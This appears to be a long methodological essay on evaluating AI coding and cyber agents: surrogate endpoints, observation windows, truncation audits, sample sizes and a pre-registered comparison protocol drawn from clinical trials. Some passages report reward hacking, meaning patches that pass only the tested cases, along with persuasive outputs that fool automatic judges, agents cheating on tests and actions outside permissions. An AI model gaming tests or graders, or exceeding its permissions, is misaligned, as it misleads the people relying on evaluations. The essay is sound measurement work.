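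If few runs reach the final goal, a milestone score can still show differences between agents. McFadyen and colleagues score agents on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, by the share of its 32 steps they complete.

Equal credit for each step is misleading if one late step stops most runs. Let cₖ be the chance that an agent gets past step k once it has reached it. If the steps have to be done in order, then

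expected milestone score = (1/32) × Σₖ c₁c₂…cₖ

chance of finishing = c₁c₂…c₃₂.

Suppose an agent gets past step 25 only 2% of the time and past every other step 99% of the time. Two different improvements would have these effects:

| Agent | Milestone score | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67% | 1.5% |
| Never fails at the other 31 steps | 76% | 2% |
| Gets past step 25 half the time | 76% | 37% |

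Both improvements raise the milestone score by about nine points, but only the second gives the agent a realistic chance of finishing. An evaluator who saw only the milestone scores could not tell the two improvements apart.

Reporting the success rate at each step among the runs that reach it is more informative. If few runs reach step 25, the evaluator can save the state just before it and start more runs from there. If fifty independent attempts at that step all failed, the 95% upper bound on its success rate, c₂₅, would be about 6%.

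Evaluators could also weight each step by how much it raises the chance of finishing. The original agent's chance of finishing rises from 1.9% when it reaches step 25 to 93% once it gets past that step, so nearly all the credit would go to step 25. But these weights reflect one agent's weakness. A new model might get through step 25 easily and then get stuck at step 30, so evaluators would need to check the weights for each new model.

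### Short tasks and long tasks

Whether short tasks can stand in for long ones depends on what the evaluator has changed. McFadyen and colleagues' harness summarizes a conversation only when it exceeds 130,000 tokens. If an evaluator tested a better summarizing method on tasks that ended before that point, the scores would not change, even if the new method doubled the success rate on long tasks. In Prentice's terms, the treatment would affect the true endpoint without affecting the surrogate.

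A new model usually does change the surrogate, and the fourth criterion then becomes the problem. Two models might each solve 90% of one-hour tasks, but after six hours only one might still keep track of which fixes it has tried. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Performance on one-hour tasks is a good surrogate for performance on the maths problems, but a doubtful one for performance on the debugging.

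Better evidence exists on using a subset of a benchmark's tasks to predict results on all of them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) covers eight agent benchmarks and reports rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between agents' predicted and true rankings. Predictions of agents' scores were less reliable, and their R² fell from 0.90 to 0.65 when the harness changed. A small set of tasks may therefore be enough to choose between agents but not to estimate how often one will succeed. The high correlations are weaker evidence that a small set can correctly rank two similar agents, because they can come mostly from large differences between strong and weak ones.

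### Coding activity and releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the effect of AI coding tools at successive stages of software development. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many developers in the same year might have been using AI without leaving a public trace. These are the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

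| Measure | Autocomplete | Coding agents used interactively |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests (proposed changes) | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

With agents that work on their own as well, the cumulative increase was 180% for commits and about 30% for releases.

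The relation between activity and releases also varied between tools. Commits rose by 199% among developers who adopted Claude Code and by 94% among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex. Releases rose by 29% with Claude Code (standard error 6) but by only 0.2% with Codex (standard error 4). Different kinds of developers may have chosen each tool, so these figures don't compare the two fairly. Still, an evaluator could not have predicted the change in releases from the change in commits.

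Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, a software-packaging tool. Even if all of that increase came from busy periods, it would explain only a small part of the 109% increase for coding agents.

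Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and publish the code. In their model, each stage needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort, and one is a poor substitute for the other. If x is the output of one stage relative to its level before AI, and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage is

(0.75 × x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Demirer and colleagues chose the model's parameters to fit the autocomplete results. Applying the formula five times, to get from lines of code to releases, converts a 228% increase in lines into a 9% increase in releases. Even an unlimited number of lines would increase releases by only about 9%. Coding agents increased releases by more than this because they also help with the later stages. The effect of extra code on releases therefore depends on which tool produced it, contrary to the fourth criterion.

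The release figures may understate the benefit. Software takes time to reach users, and the effect on releases was still growing gradually during the 30 weeks of observation. A count of releases also misses any increase in how much each one contains. However, more software doesn't necessarily mean more benefit to users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in major marketplaces but no rise in total use of new apps in their first three months.

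Studies that measure only coding activity can't detect this loss. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI raised quarterly output by 3.6%, but measures output by code contributions, an early stage in the process.

Benchmark scores are even further from effects at work. In early 2025, the best models could complete 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, but METR's randomized trial found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. Those models are now old, and one trial can't show whether higher scores lead to larger benefits. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term "proxy displacement" for treating a convenient metric as a valid measure of something more complex without evidence that it is one.

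### Training on the surrogate

A surrogate that worked for older models can stop working when developers train new models to do well on it. Suppose models have improved mostly by understanding code better, which helps them both pass tests and write acceptable patches. Test results and patch acceptability would then be strongly related. If a developer starts rewarding a model directly for passing tests, a patch that handles only the tested cases earns the same reward as a real fix, so the pass rate can rise without the model understanding code any better.

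METR raised this concern in 2025 because much recent training has used rewards that a program can check automatically. The change from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet is consistent with it. The number of patches that passed the tests rose from 30 to 51, and the number of passing patches in which maintainers found faults in core functionality also rose. METR did not test whether training caused this, and more passing patches would mean more faulty ones even if the fault rate stayed the same.

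Automatic judges have the same weakness. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, shows that if a judge is equally accurate for two versions of a system, its errors only change the size of the measured difference. If its accuracy differs between versions, the errors can reverse the result.

For example, suppose 50% of an old model's answers are good, and the judge approves 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. The old model scores 55%. A new model gives good answers only 45% of the time, but it writes more persuasively, so the judge approves 40% of its bad answers. The new model scores 62.5%. Running more tasks would make the estimate of this false improvement more precise but would not remove the error.

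### Checking a surrogate across many models

The best protection is to do what Buyse and colleagues did with clinical trials, and check whether differences in the surrogate predict differences in the true endpoint. For each pair of models, let α be the difference in their surrogate scores and β the difference in their true endpoints. The evaluator fits the line β = bα, which has no intercept because swapping the two models reverses both signs. For a new pair whose surrogate scores differ by d, the 95% prediction interval is

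b × d ± t × s × √(2 + d²/Q).

s is the typical distance of individual models from the fitted line, Q is the sum of the squared distances of the surrogate scores from their mean, and t comes from Student's t distribution with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are models. The formula includes the 2 because each of the two new models can lie off the line.

Nobody appears to have published this check for agents in 2025 or 2026 using human acceptance or another true endpoint. Cognition's scores for eight models on two versions of FrontierCode are enough to illustrate the calculation, with version 1.1 as the surrogate and the harder version 2.0 standing in for the true endpoint.

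| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The slope b is 2.5 and the R² across models is 0.88, which looks excellent. The prediction intervals are much less encouraging:

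| Lead on version 1.1 | Predicted lead on version 2.0 | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 points | −11 to 16 |
| 3 points | 7 points | −6 to 21 |
| 6 points | 15 points | 0.4 to 29 |

A model needs a lead of about six points on version 1.1 before we can be confident that it will also lead on version 2.0. SWE-2 was 2.4 points ahead of Grok 4.7 on version 1.1 and 4.7 points behind on version 2.0. That deficit is well within the interval for a 2.4-point lead.

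The eight models form 28 pairs, but these are not independent results, and treating them as independent would put the necessary lead at about four points, which is too low. The fit also depends heavily on the two strongest models. Without them, the slope falls to 1.3 and the R² to 0.53. The same company built both versions with similar methods, so human acceptance would probably be harder to predict.

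A real check would need more models, from several developers. It should also fit the line only to the older models and test whether the prediction intervals contain the newest generation's results. This would show whether recent training had changed the relation.

Schultzberg's work at Spotify comes closest to such a check. He studies whether a product change's effect on an offline evaluation predicts its effect on users. He proves that Prentice's conditions can hold within every experiment while the offline effects don't predict the effects on users at all. The reverse can also happen, so checking the conditions in one experiment can't replace comparing effects across many.

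Schultzberg also corrects for measurement error, which can make a good surrogate look poor. In one of the paper's examples, the true R² is 0.6, but error in both effects reduces the observed value to 0.24. Subtracting the known error variances recovers the true value. The team then uses the corrected relation to decide what to do with each new change. They release it if the estimated risk that it doesn't help is low enough, drop it if the chance that it helps is low enough, and otherwise run an experiment on users.

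Schultzberg tried this on 183 changes from an archive of experiments by the news site Upworthy. The relation was weak even though both effects were measured precisely, and the rule sent all 183 changes to an experiment. The data did not come from agent runs, so we can't infer from it how well agent benchmarks would do.

A team that uses such a rule also stops measuring the true endpoint for changes it releases or drops on the surrogate alone, so it loses the evidence needed to check the rule. Schultzberg recommends running experiments on a random share of these changes anyway. For a coding agent, that could mean asking maintainers to review a random sample of patches from every new model, including models with clearly better test scores.

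## Fixing the window and endpoint before the runs

Every choice in the earlier sections, from the clock to the surrogate, has several defensible options. An evaluator who has already seen the results can usually find a combination that favours one agent, often without meaning to. The remedy is to write the choices down before the runs begin.

### CLASS: six months of a longer trial

In September 2000 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published CLASS, a trial of the painkiller celecoxib (Celebrex) in about 8,000 arthritis patients. Half took celecoxib and half took ibuprofen or diclofenac, older drugs that can cause ulcers. The article covered six months of treatment, during which 11 patients on celecoxib and 20 on the older drugs had serious ulcer complications such as bleeding.

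The article had combined the first six months of two longer trials, although the later data already existed. The full results, which the US Food and Drug Administration made public in 2001, included 17 complications in patients taking celecoxib and 21 in the comparison groups. Six of the seven complications after six months were in patients taking celecoxib, so most of the drug's advantage had disappeared.

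The researchers stopped at six months because patients with stomach trouble were leaving the diclofenac group faster. Those who stayed were less prone to ulcers, which made the later comparison unfair to celecoxib. That is a real problem, but the researchers could have written a rule for dropouts into the protocols, and readers needed to see both the six-month and later results. In 2002 Peter Jüni and colleagues pointed out in the *BMJ* that the article departed from the protocols in its follow-up time, outcomes and analysis.

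An evaluator can drift into the same position. If one agent's runs go wrong after the first hour, the evaluator can nearly always find something odd about those runs that seems to justify reporting the one-hour result.

### Repeated looks and the best of several windows

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two identical agents. Suppose the evaluator tests after each of five equal batches of runs and stops at the first significant result. The chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. (Five independent tests would give 23%, but here each test reuses the earlier runs.)

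Trying several windows on finished data has a similar effect. With a log-rank test and five windows that each add the same number of events, the chance that at least one window shows a "significant" difference is again about 14%. Looking several times is acceptable if the evaluator plans for it. With five looks, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each one brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5%.

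Stopping early also exaggerates effects, because a trial is most likely to cross the threshold when chance has inflated the apparent effect. In a 2010 review, Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 completed trials on the same questions. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the completed trials. If a treatment cut deaths by 20% in the completed trials, it would appear to cut them by 43% in a typical stopped trial.

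Some statisticians objected that this comparison can exaggerate the difference, because trials that ran to the end include those in which chance worked against the treatment, and so can understate its effect. The true effect probably lies between the two groups' estimates. Even so, the exaggeration occurred with or without a formal stopping rule, and it was large mainly in trials with fewer than 500 events. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so five runs of each make only 445 attempts and can't produce 500 successes.

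### From the decision to the estimand

"Which agent is better?" doesn't determine a window, but a specific decision usually does:

| Decision | Window | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent to buy for bug fixes | As long as users will wait | Patches that maintainers accept |
| Whether a model could help an attacker | Until more budget stops helping | Any successful attack |
| Whether an agent can work unattended | Length of a real deployment, plus time for harm to appear | First serious violation |
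| How fast models are improving | The same budget every year, plus a larger one | Success on a fixed set of tasks |

NIST, the US standards agency, also starts from the purpose of the evaluation. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The guide covers agents as well as language models, and its first part is about defining objectives and choosing benchmarks to suit them. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a more general draft from August, sets out four stages for building a custom assessment from an organization's objectives.

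The evaluator then turns the decision into an estimand. For the first row of the table, it might be the difference between two agents' probabilities of submitting an acceptable patch within two hours on the company's own bug reports, counting any interruption the agent causes as a failure. This specifies the tasks, endpoint, window and treatment of interrupted runs. If people in the company disagree about any of these, the disagreement is much easier to resolve before the runs.

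If the evaluator plans to measure a surrogate, the plan should also name the true endpoint. Under the CONSORT extension for surrogate endpoints, medical researchers should state that their main outcome is a surrogate, why they used it, and what evidence supports it. For many coding benchmarks, evaluators would have to report that passing tests predicts acceptance only roughly, and less well for some models than for others.

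### Choosing the clock and the window

Evaluators should measure the observation window in the unit that limits the agent when it is deployed. This is elapsed time if people are waiting, money if the budget is the constraint, and usually tokens if the question is what a model can do at all. They should enforce the limit in the same unit.

Intended use often determines the length of the window too. When it doesn't, the evaluator needs to run a pilot to find where the curve levels off. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether increasing a model's budget still lets it solve harder tasks.

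In a small pilot, the curve can easily look flat when it isn't. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks with an eight-hour limit and solves nothing new after the fourth hour. The 95% upper bound on the share of tasks it would solve in those last four hours is still 14%. With 100 tasks, the bound is 3%.

The lengths of successful runs are also a poor guide to setting a limit. *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 combinations of model and harness on simulated office work and capped each response at 1,024 tokens. When agents had 128 tools to choose from instead of 8, six of the combinations hit the cap in 31% to 70% of runs, almost always before using any tool, even though 99% of responses in successful runs used 476 tokens or fewer. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, those six hit it in at most 1.4% of runs, and the apparent drop in performance from the longer tool menu shrank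 from 44 percentage points to 3.

Successful runs all finished within the cap, so their lengths can't show how much longer the failed runs needed. A time limit set at, for example, twice the average time of past successes has the same problem.

The window must at least be long enough for a correct solution. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired limits in Terminal-Bench, they generally allowed at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed. They decided against tuning each limit to the agents because that would take repeated experiments and add another subjective choice. Their rule helps identify tasks that are impossible within the limit, but agents may still be unable to finish a task that meets it. In *ToolBottleneckBench*, success was 85% on tasks that needed 14 tool calls and zero on tasks that needed 30, where 69 of 80 runs exceeded the budget of 128,000 tokens.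 On a separate set of 30-call tasks, ordinary agents used an average of about 130,000 tokens, while a simple program that made most of the calls itself used about 21,000. A limit based on the program's use would have seemed ample but been too low for the ordinary agents.

### Machines are part of the window

Memory and processor limits also need to be fixed before the runs. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for these limits, and scores under the strictest and loosest differed by six percentage points, more than the gap between many neighbouring models on leaderboards.

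When the resource cap was raised from three times the recommended level to no cap, crashes fell by 1.6 points and success rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes can explain less than half the gain. The rest probably came from agents using approaches that need a lot of memory. In that range, the extra resources made the test easier. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.5 points.

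Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system stops the program. The gap between them should be small enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. Anthropic also advises readers to distrust leads of less than three points unless the evaluator has documented and matched the settings. Terminal-Bench 4.0 credits the Anthropic post's author with the method it used to calibrate its own resources.

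### A rule for every ending

The plan should list the ways a run can end and say which takes priority if two apply. Xu and colleagues record one ending for every failed run, checking first for the cap on responses, then for the other budgets, and only later for a wrong conclusion. Of 3,725 failures, 91.5% ended at a limit of the harness and 5.5% with a wrong conclusion. The 91.5% partly reflects a strict design that allowed agents only two more tool calls than the minimum. But without these labels a reader would have misunderstood the failures, because the grader attributed 849 of them to choosing the wrong tool when the agent had not used any tool.

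Agents with similar scores can also fail in different ways. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents 30 arithmetic problems and a calculator that was sometimes wrong. The model nemotron-3-ultra solved 20, submitted no wrong answers and hit the step limit on the other 10. gpt-oss-20b solved 24, got three wrong and failed to finish three. Adeniji and colleagues recommend reporting each run's label together with whether the run was cut off.

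Some graders only accept runs in which the agent chose to stop. For a run that was cut off, *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) says the evaluator can either let it continue to its natural end or grade the state it left behind and report the result as partial credit. The paper rejects relabeling the run so that the grader will score it, calling this "a fabricated label rather than a measurement."

Automatic judges also have a window, set by their token limit. In *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), a model used as a judge ran out of tokens in 63.3% of 2,000 responses, but the software still extracted verdicts from the truncated responses. The researchers discarded the whole condition.

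### A quick audit for cut-off runs

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, check how much cut-offs matter by multiplying the cut-off rate r by Δ, the pass rate of cut-off answers minus that of finished ones. They flag a result if the product is at least four percentage points in either direction. They applied this check to single answers with a token limit, but the arithmetic is the same for agent runs.

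On a test of following instructions, Phi-4-reasoning-plus ran out of tokens in 48.5% of attempts, and the pass rate for those attempts was 45 percentage points lower than for the rest. Multiplying the two figures gives 22 points, far above the threshold. Among nine other models on four tests each, only one of the 36 results exceeded the threshold, at 10 points. That model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had got stuck producing endless accent marks, so a higher limit would not have helped. Someone still has to read the runs that the audit flags to find out what went wrong.

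Wang and colleagues describe the product as a worst case, which is too optimistic. If p is the pass rate of finished runs, the overall pass rate is

(1 − r) × p + r × (p + Δ) = p + r × Δ.

r × Δ is exactly how much the score would change if the evaluator dropped the cut-off runs. Suppose 10% of runs are cut off and none of them pass, while 30% of the rest do. The product is three points, which is under the threshold. But if every cut-off run would have passed with more time, a longer window would raise the score by ten points.

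To get the true worst case, the evaluator counts all cut-off runs as failures and then all of them as successes. The resulting range can be wide. Xu and colleagues' bounds for the effect of the longer tool menu ran from a loss of 13.9 points to a gain of 1.3, so they had to repeat the runs with the higher cap to find out whether it did any harm. They had decided beforehand that a change of less than five points would not count as important.

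### How many runs

For a time-to-event endpoint, the precision of a comparison depends on the number of events. With equal groups, a log-rank test at the 5% level and 80% power, the number needed is about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (log HR)²,

where HR is the hazard ratio the evaluator wants to be able to detect. For a ratio of 0.5, this gives 66 events across both agents.

| Hazard ratio | Events needed | Runs if 60% have the event | Runs if 3% have it |
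|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66 | 110 | 2,200 |
| 0.7 | 247 | about 410 | about 8,200 |
| 0.8 | 631 | about 1,050 | about 21,000 |

An evaluation large enough to compare success rates is usually far too small to compare rates of rare violations. A longer window helps if it adds events, which is another reason to use long runs when the endpoint is a failure.

The formula assumes independent runs and a constant hazard ratio. Runs of the same task are rarely independent, so for success by a fixed time it's better to plan around tasks. If both agents attempt every task m times, the number of tasks needed to detect a difference δ with the same power is about

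7.85 × (σ² + 2w/m) / δ².

Here σ is how much the agents' true difference varies from task to task, and w is the average run-to-run variance within a task, both estimated from a pilot. With σ = 0.3, w = 0.1 and a difference of ten points:

| Runs per task for each agent | Tasks needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | 456 |
| 2 | 150 | 600 |
| 5 | 103 | 1,030 |

New tasks are a better use of money than repeated runs if they are available. But repeated runs can show whether an agent always fails the same tasks or fails unpredictably, a difference that average scores can hide. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) emphasizes this benefit, since only the first kind of failure is easy to plan around. The Princeton researchers used five runs per task and want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an optional setting. Bjarnason and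 colleagues found that the standard deviation of single-run scores exceeded 1.5 points even with the models' randomness set to zero, so repeated runs matter at that setting too.

The plan should also name the statistical model. NIST's AI 800-3, from February 2026, recommends considering mixed models, which estimate a separate difficulty for each question. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, mixed models often measured uncertainty more precisely than the usual methods.

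Finally, the evaluator writes down when the runs will stop. The simplest rule is to finish all of them before doing any significance tests. Adding runs until the result becomes significant is the same as testing the data repeatedly, even if nobody planned it.

### A complete protocol

Suppose a software company uses coding agent A and is considering agent B. Maintainers hand over a bug report and come back to it two hours later. Before any of the main runs, the company writes this plan:

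| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Decision | Switch to B if its lead is at least 5 points and the 95% interval excludes zero |
| Tasks | 150 of the company's own past bug reports, none of them used in the pilot |
| Estimand | Difference in the probability of an acceptable patch within two hours, with endings the agent causes counted as failures |
| Clock and window | Two hours of elapsed time, which both agents know about |
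| True endpoint | The patch passes hidden tests, and a maintainer who doesn't know which agent wrote it would merge it |
| Surrogate | Hidden tests alone, reported but not used for the decision |
| Unwanted event | First action outside the agent's permissions, with each machine watched for eight hours from the start of the run |
| τ | Two hours, for the mean time without an acceptable patch |
| Machines | Same guaranteed memory and upper limit for both agents, which take turns over five days |
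| Number of runs | Two per task for each agent, 600 in total |
| Stopping rule | No comparison until all 600 are finished, and an early stop only for a serious violation |
| Sensitivity analyses | One-hour window, four-hour limit on 50 tasks, tests alone, cut-off runs dropped, server faults counted both ways |

The agents take turns because the model provider's speed varies with the time of day. The company observes the machines for eight hours, regardless of when the agent finishes, to avoid the mistake made in the VIGOR trial, where harms were counted for a shorter time than benefits. Maintainers also review 40 randomly chosen patches that failed the tests, in case the tests reject good work.

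If several endings apply to a run, the first one in this list decides:

| Ending | Rule |
|---|---|
| Server fault unrelated to the agent | Resume from the saved state, or count as a failure if that is impossible |
| Fault the agent caused | Failure |
| Cheating on the tests | Failure, reported separately |
| Two-hour limit | Failure |
| Full context window | Failure |
| Giving up or refusing | Failure |
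| Submitted patch | Hidden tests, then a maintainer |

When the endpoint is an unwanted event, a run that an unrelated fault ends first counts as censored. Other endings before the event are competing events, because the agent would stop at the same point in real use.

The company also draws up its reporting table now and leaves the numbers blank. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, describes a strict form of this in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Evaluators write, review and approve both the experiments and a draft report of the results before they start working with the model. The guide formally excludes agent evaluations but says many of its practices apply to them.

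After the runs, the table might look like this:

| Result | Agent A | Agent B | B minus A (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted within two hours** | **96 of 300 (32%)** | **123 of 300 (41%)** | **9 points (2 to 16)** |
| Passed the tests, maintainer rejected | 48 | 75 | |
| Failed the tests | 90 | 51 | |
| Cheated | 3 | 6 | |
| Gave up or refused | 18 | 12 | |
| Full context window | 6 | 3 | |
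| Cut off at two hours | 36 | 27 | |
| Server fault, could not resume | 3 | 3 | |
| Mean time without an acceptable patch, up to two hours | 96 minutes | 94 minutes | −2 minutes |
| Runs with an unwanted action | 9 (3.0%) | 4 (1.3%) | Too few to compare |

| Sensitivity analysis | Agent A | Agent B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted within one hour | 27% | 28% | 1 point |
| Four-hour limit, 50 tasks | 36% | 44% | 8 points (−7 to 23) |
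| Passed the tests | 48% | 66% | 18 points |
| Cut-off runs dropped | 36% | 45% | 9 points |
| Server faults counted either way | 32–33% | 41–42% | 8 to 10 points |

The company switches to B. Someone who wanted to keep A could have reported the one-hour result, where the agents are level. B's developer could have reported the test results, where B's lead is twice as large. Both figures are true, and without the plan there would be no obvious reason to prefer the 9-point lead in the first row.

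The truncation audit gives 4.4 points for A and 4.1 for B, so it flags both. That doesn't matter for this decision, because a patch that arrives after two hours is too late for the maintainers. It would matter to someone who wanted to know which agent can eventually fix more bugs. If all of A's cut-off runs and none of B's would have succeeded, A would be three points ahead.

The 13 unwanted actions are far short of the 66 needed to detect a halving of the hazard (a hazard ratio of 0.5), so the company should not describe B as safer. It could have predicted this shortfall before the runs. At a rate of about 3%, 600 runs produce 18 events, which give roughly a 31% chance of detecting even an effect that large.

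### The objection of cost

The largest expense in this protocol is maintainers' time. They would review the 342 patches that passed and the 40 that didn't, which would take about 127 hours at 20 minutes each. Maintainers in METR's study of SWE-bench patches reviewed a similar number, so this much review is realistic, but many teams can't afford it.

A team with less money can run each task once if it has more tasks, or it can plan an interim look at the results. With one look halfway through and one at the end, a common rule requires a p-value below about 0.005 at the first and 0.048 at the second. The final test is then almost as sensitive as it would have been without the interim look. If the difference is already very clear halfway through, the team can stop and spend half as much, though its estimate of the difference will probably be exaggerated.

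The pilot also reduces the number of tasks left for the main evaluation. The International Network calls tuning on the data used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. That tuning share is too large for this kind of comparison, because with 200 bug reports, it would leave at most 60 for the main result, with a 95% interval of about ±11 points. The Network also says the absolute size of each set matters more than the percentages. Choosing a window takes fewer tasks than improving prompts, and if the intended use already determines the window, the pilot only has to estimate variances and find rules that don't work.

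Writing the plan takes very little work compared with doing the runs. A team that can do only 50 runs needs the plan even more, because results from small samples vary more, which leaves more accidental patterns to choose from.

### When the plan turns out to be wrong

A fixed plan can also commit an evaluator to a mistake, such as a limit that cuts off half the runs. Evaluators can correct such mistakes as clinical researchers do, by openly amending the protocol. *CleanScore* (2026), which presents a method for auditing benchmarks, raised the token limit for two models on school maths questions, changed how it read their answers, and reported the changes as a numbered amendment. Cut-offs fell to zero and Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 71% to 93%, close to its published figure. Because both changes were made together, the 22-point gain can't be attributed to the limit alone. When the researchers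 let three other models finish nearly all their answers, earlier findings of no difference held up.

Refusing to amend would have left a badly wrong score in place. How much to trust an amendment depends on what the evaluator knew when making it. In the company's study, someone could check the endings of the first 100 runs with the agents' names removed. If 40 had been cut off, the company could extend the limit for both agents without knowing which would benefit. If that person had already seen that B was behind, the amendment would deserve much less trust, and the report should give the original result first.

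The plan should also limit how many times the window can grow. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, successive increases cut truncation from 80% to 50% and then to 31%. The researchers suspected that the remaining truncations reflected the difficulty of the problems at least as much as the budget. After one or two extensions, it is usually better to report each agent's truncation rate and accept a range.

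### When models outgrow the window

A window that was long enough for last year's models may be too short for this year's. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, AISI notes that a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. Evaluators choosing a token limit in 2025 would not have set it that high.

An evaluator can prepare for this by setting both the window's length and a rule for changing it. For example, they might commit to doubling the limit for the next round if more than 10% of the leading agent's runs are cut off, or if the last doubling added more than two points. The thresholds require judgement, but choosing them before the runs keeps the decision from depending on whose model would benefit.

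Results from a new window can't be compared directly with older ones, so it makes sense to run a few models at both settings. If two older models each gain three points from the longer window and the newest gains 15, most of the newest model's gain reflects its ability to use the extra time. Reporting both settings helps because the old one alone would hide this progress and the new one alone would make it look sudden.

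The tasks should also be fixed before the runs. Buchanan and colleagues treat each version of Terminal-Bench as a numbered release with a public record of changes. After their repairs, the overall ranking hardly changed, but some agents rose or fell by up to three places. Reports should therefore state the benchmark version as well as the window with each score, and comparing two agents tested on different versions requires new runs.
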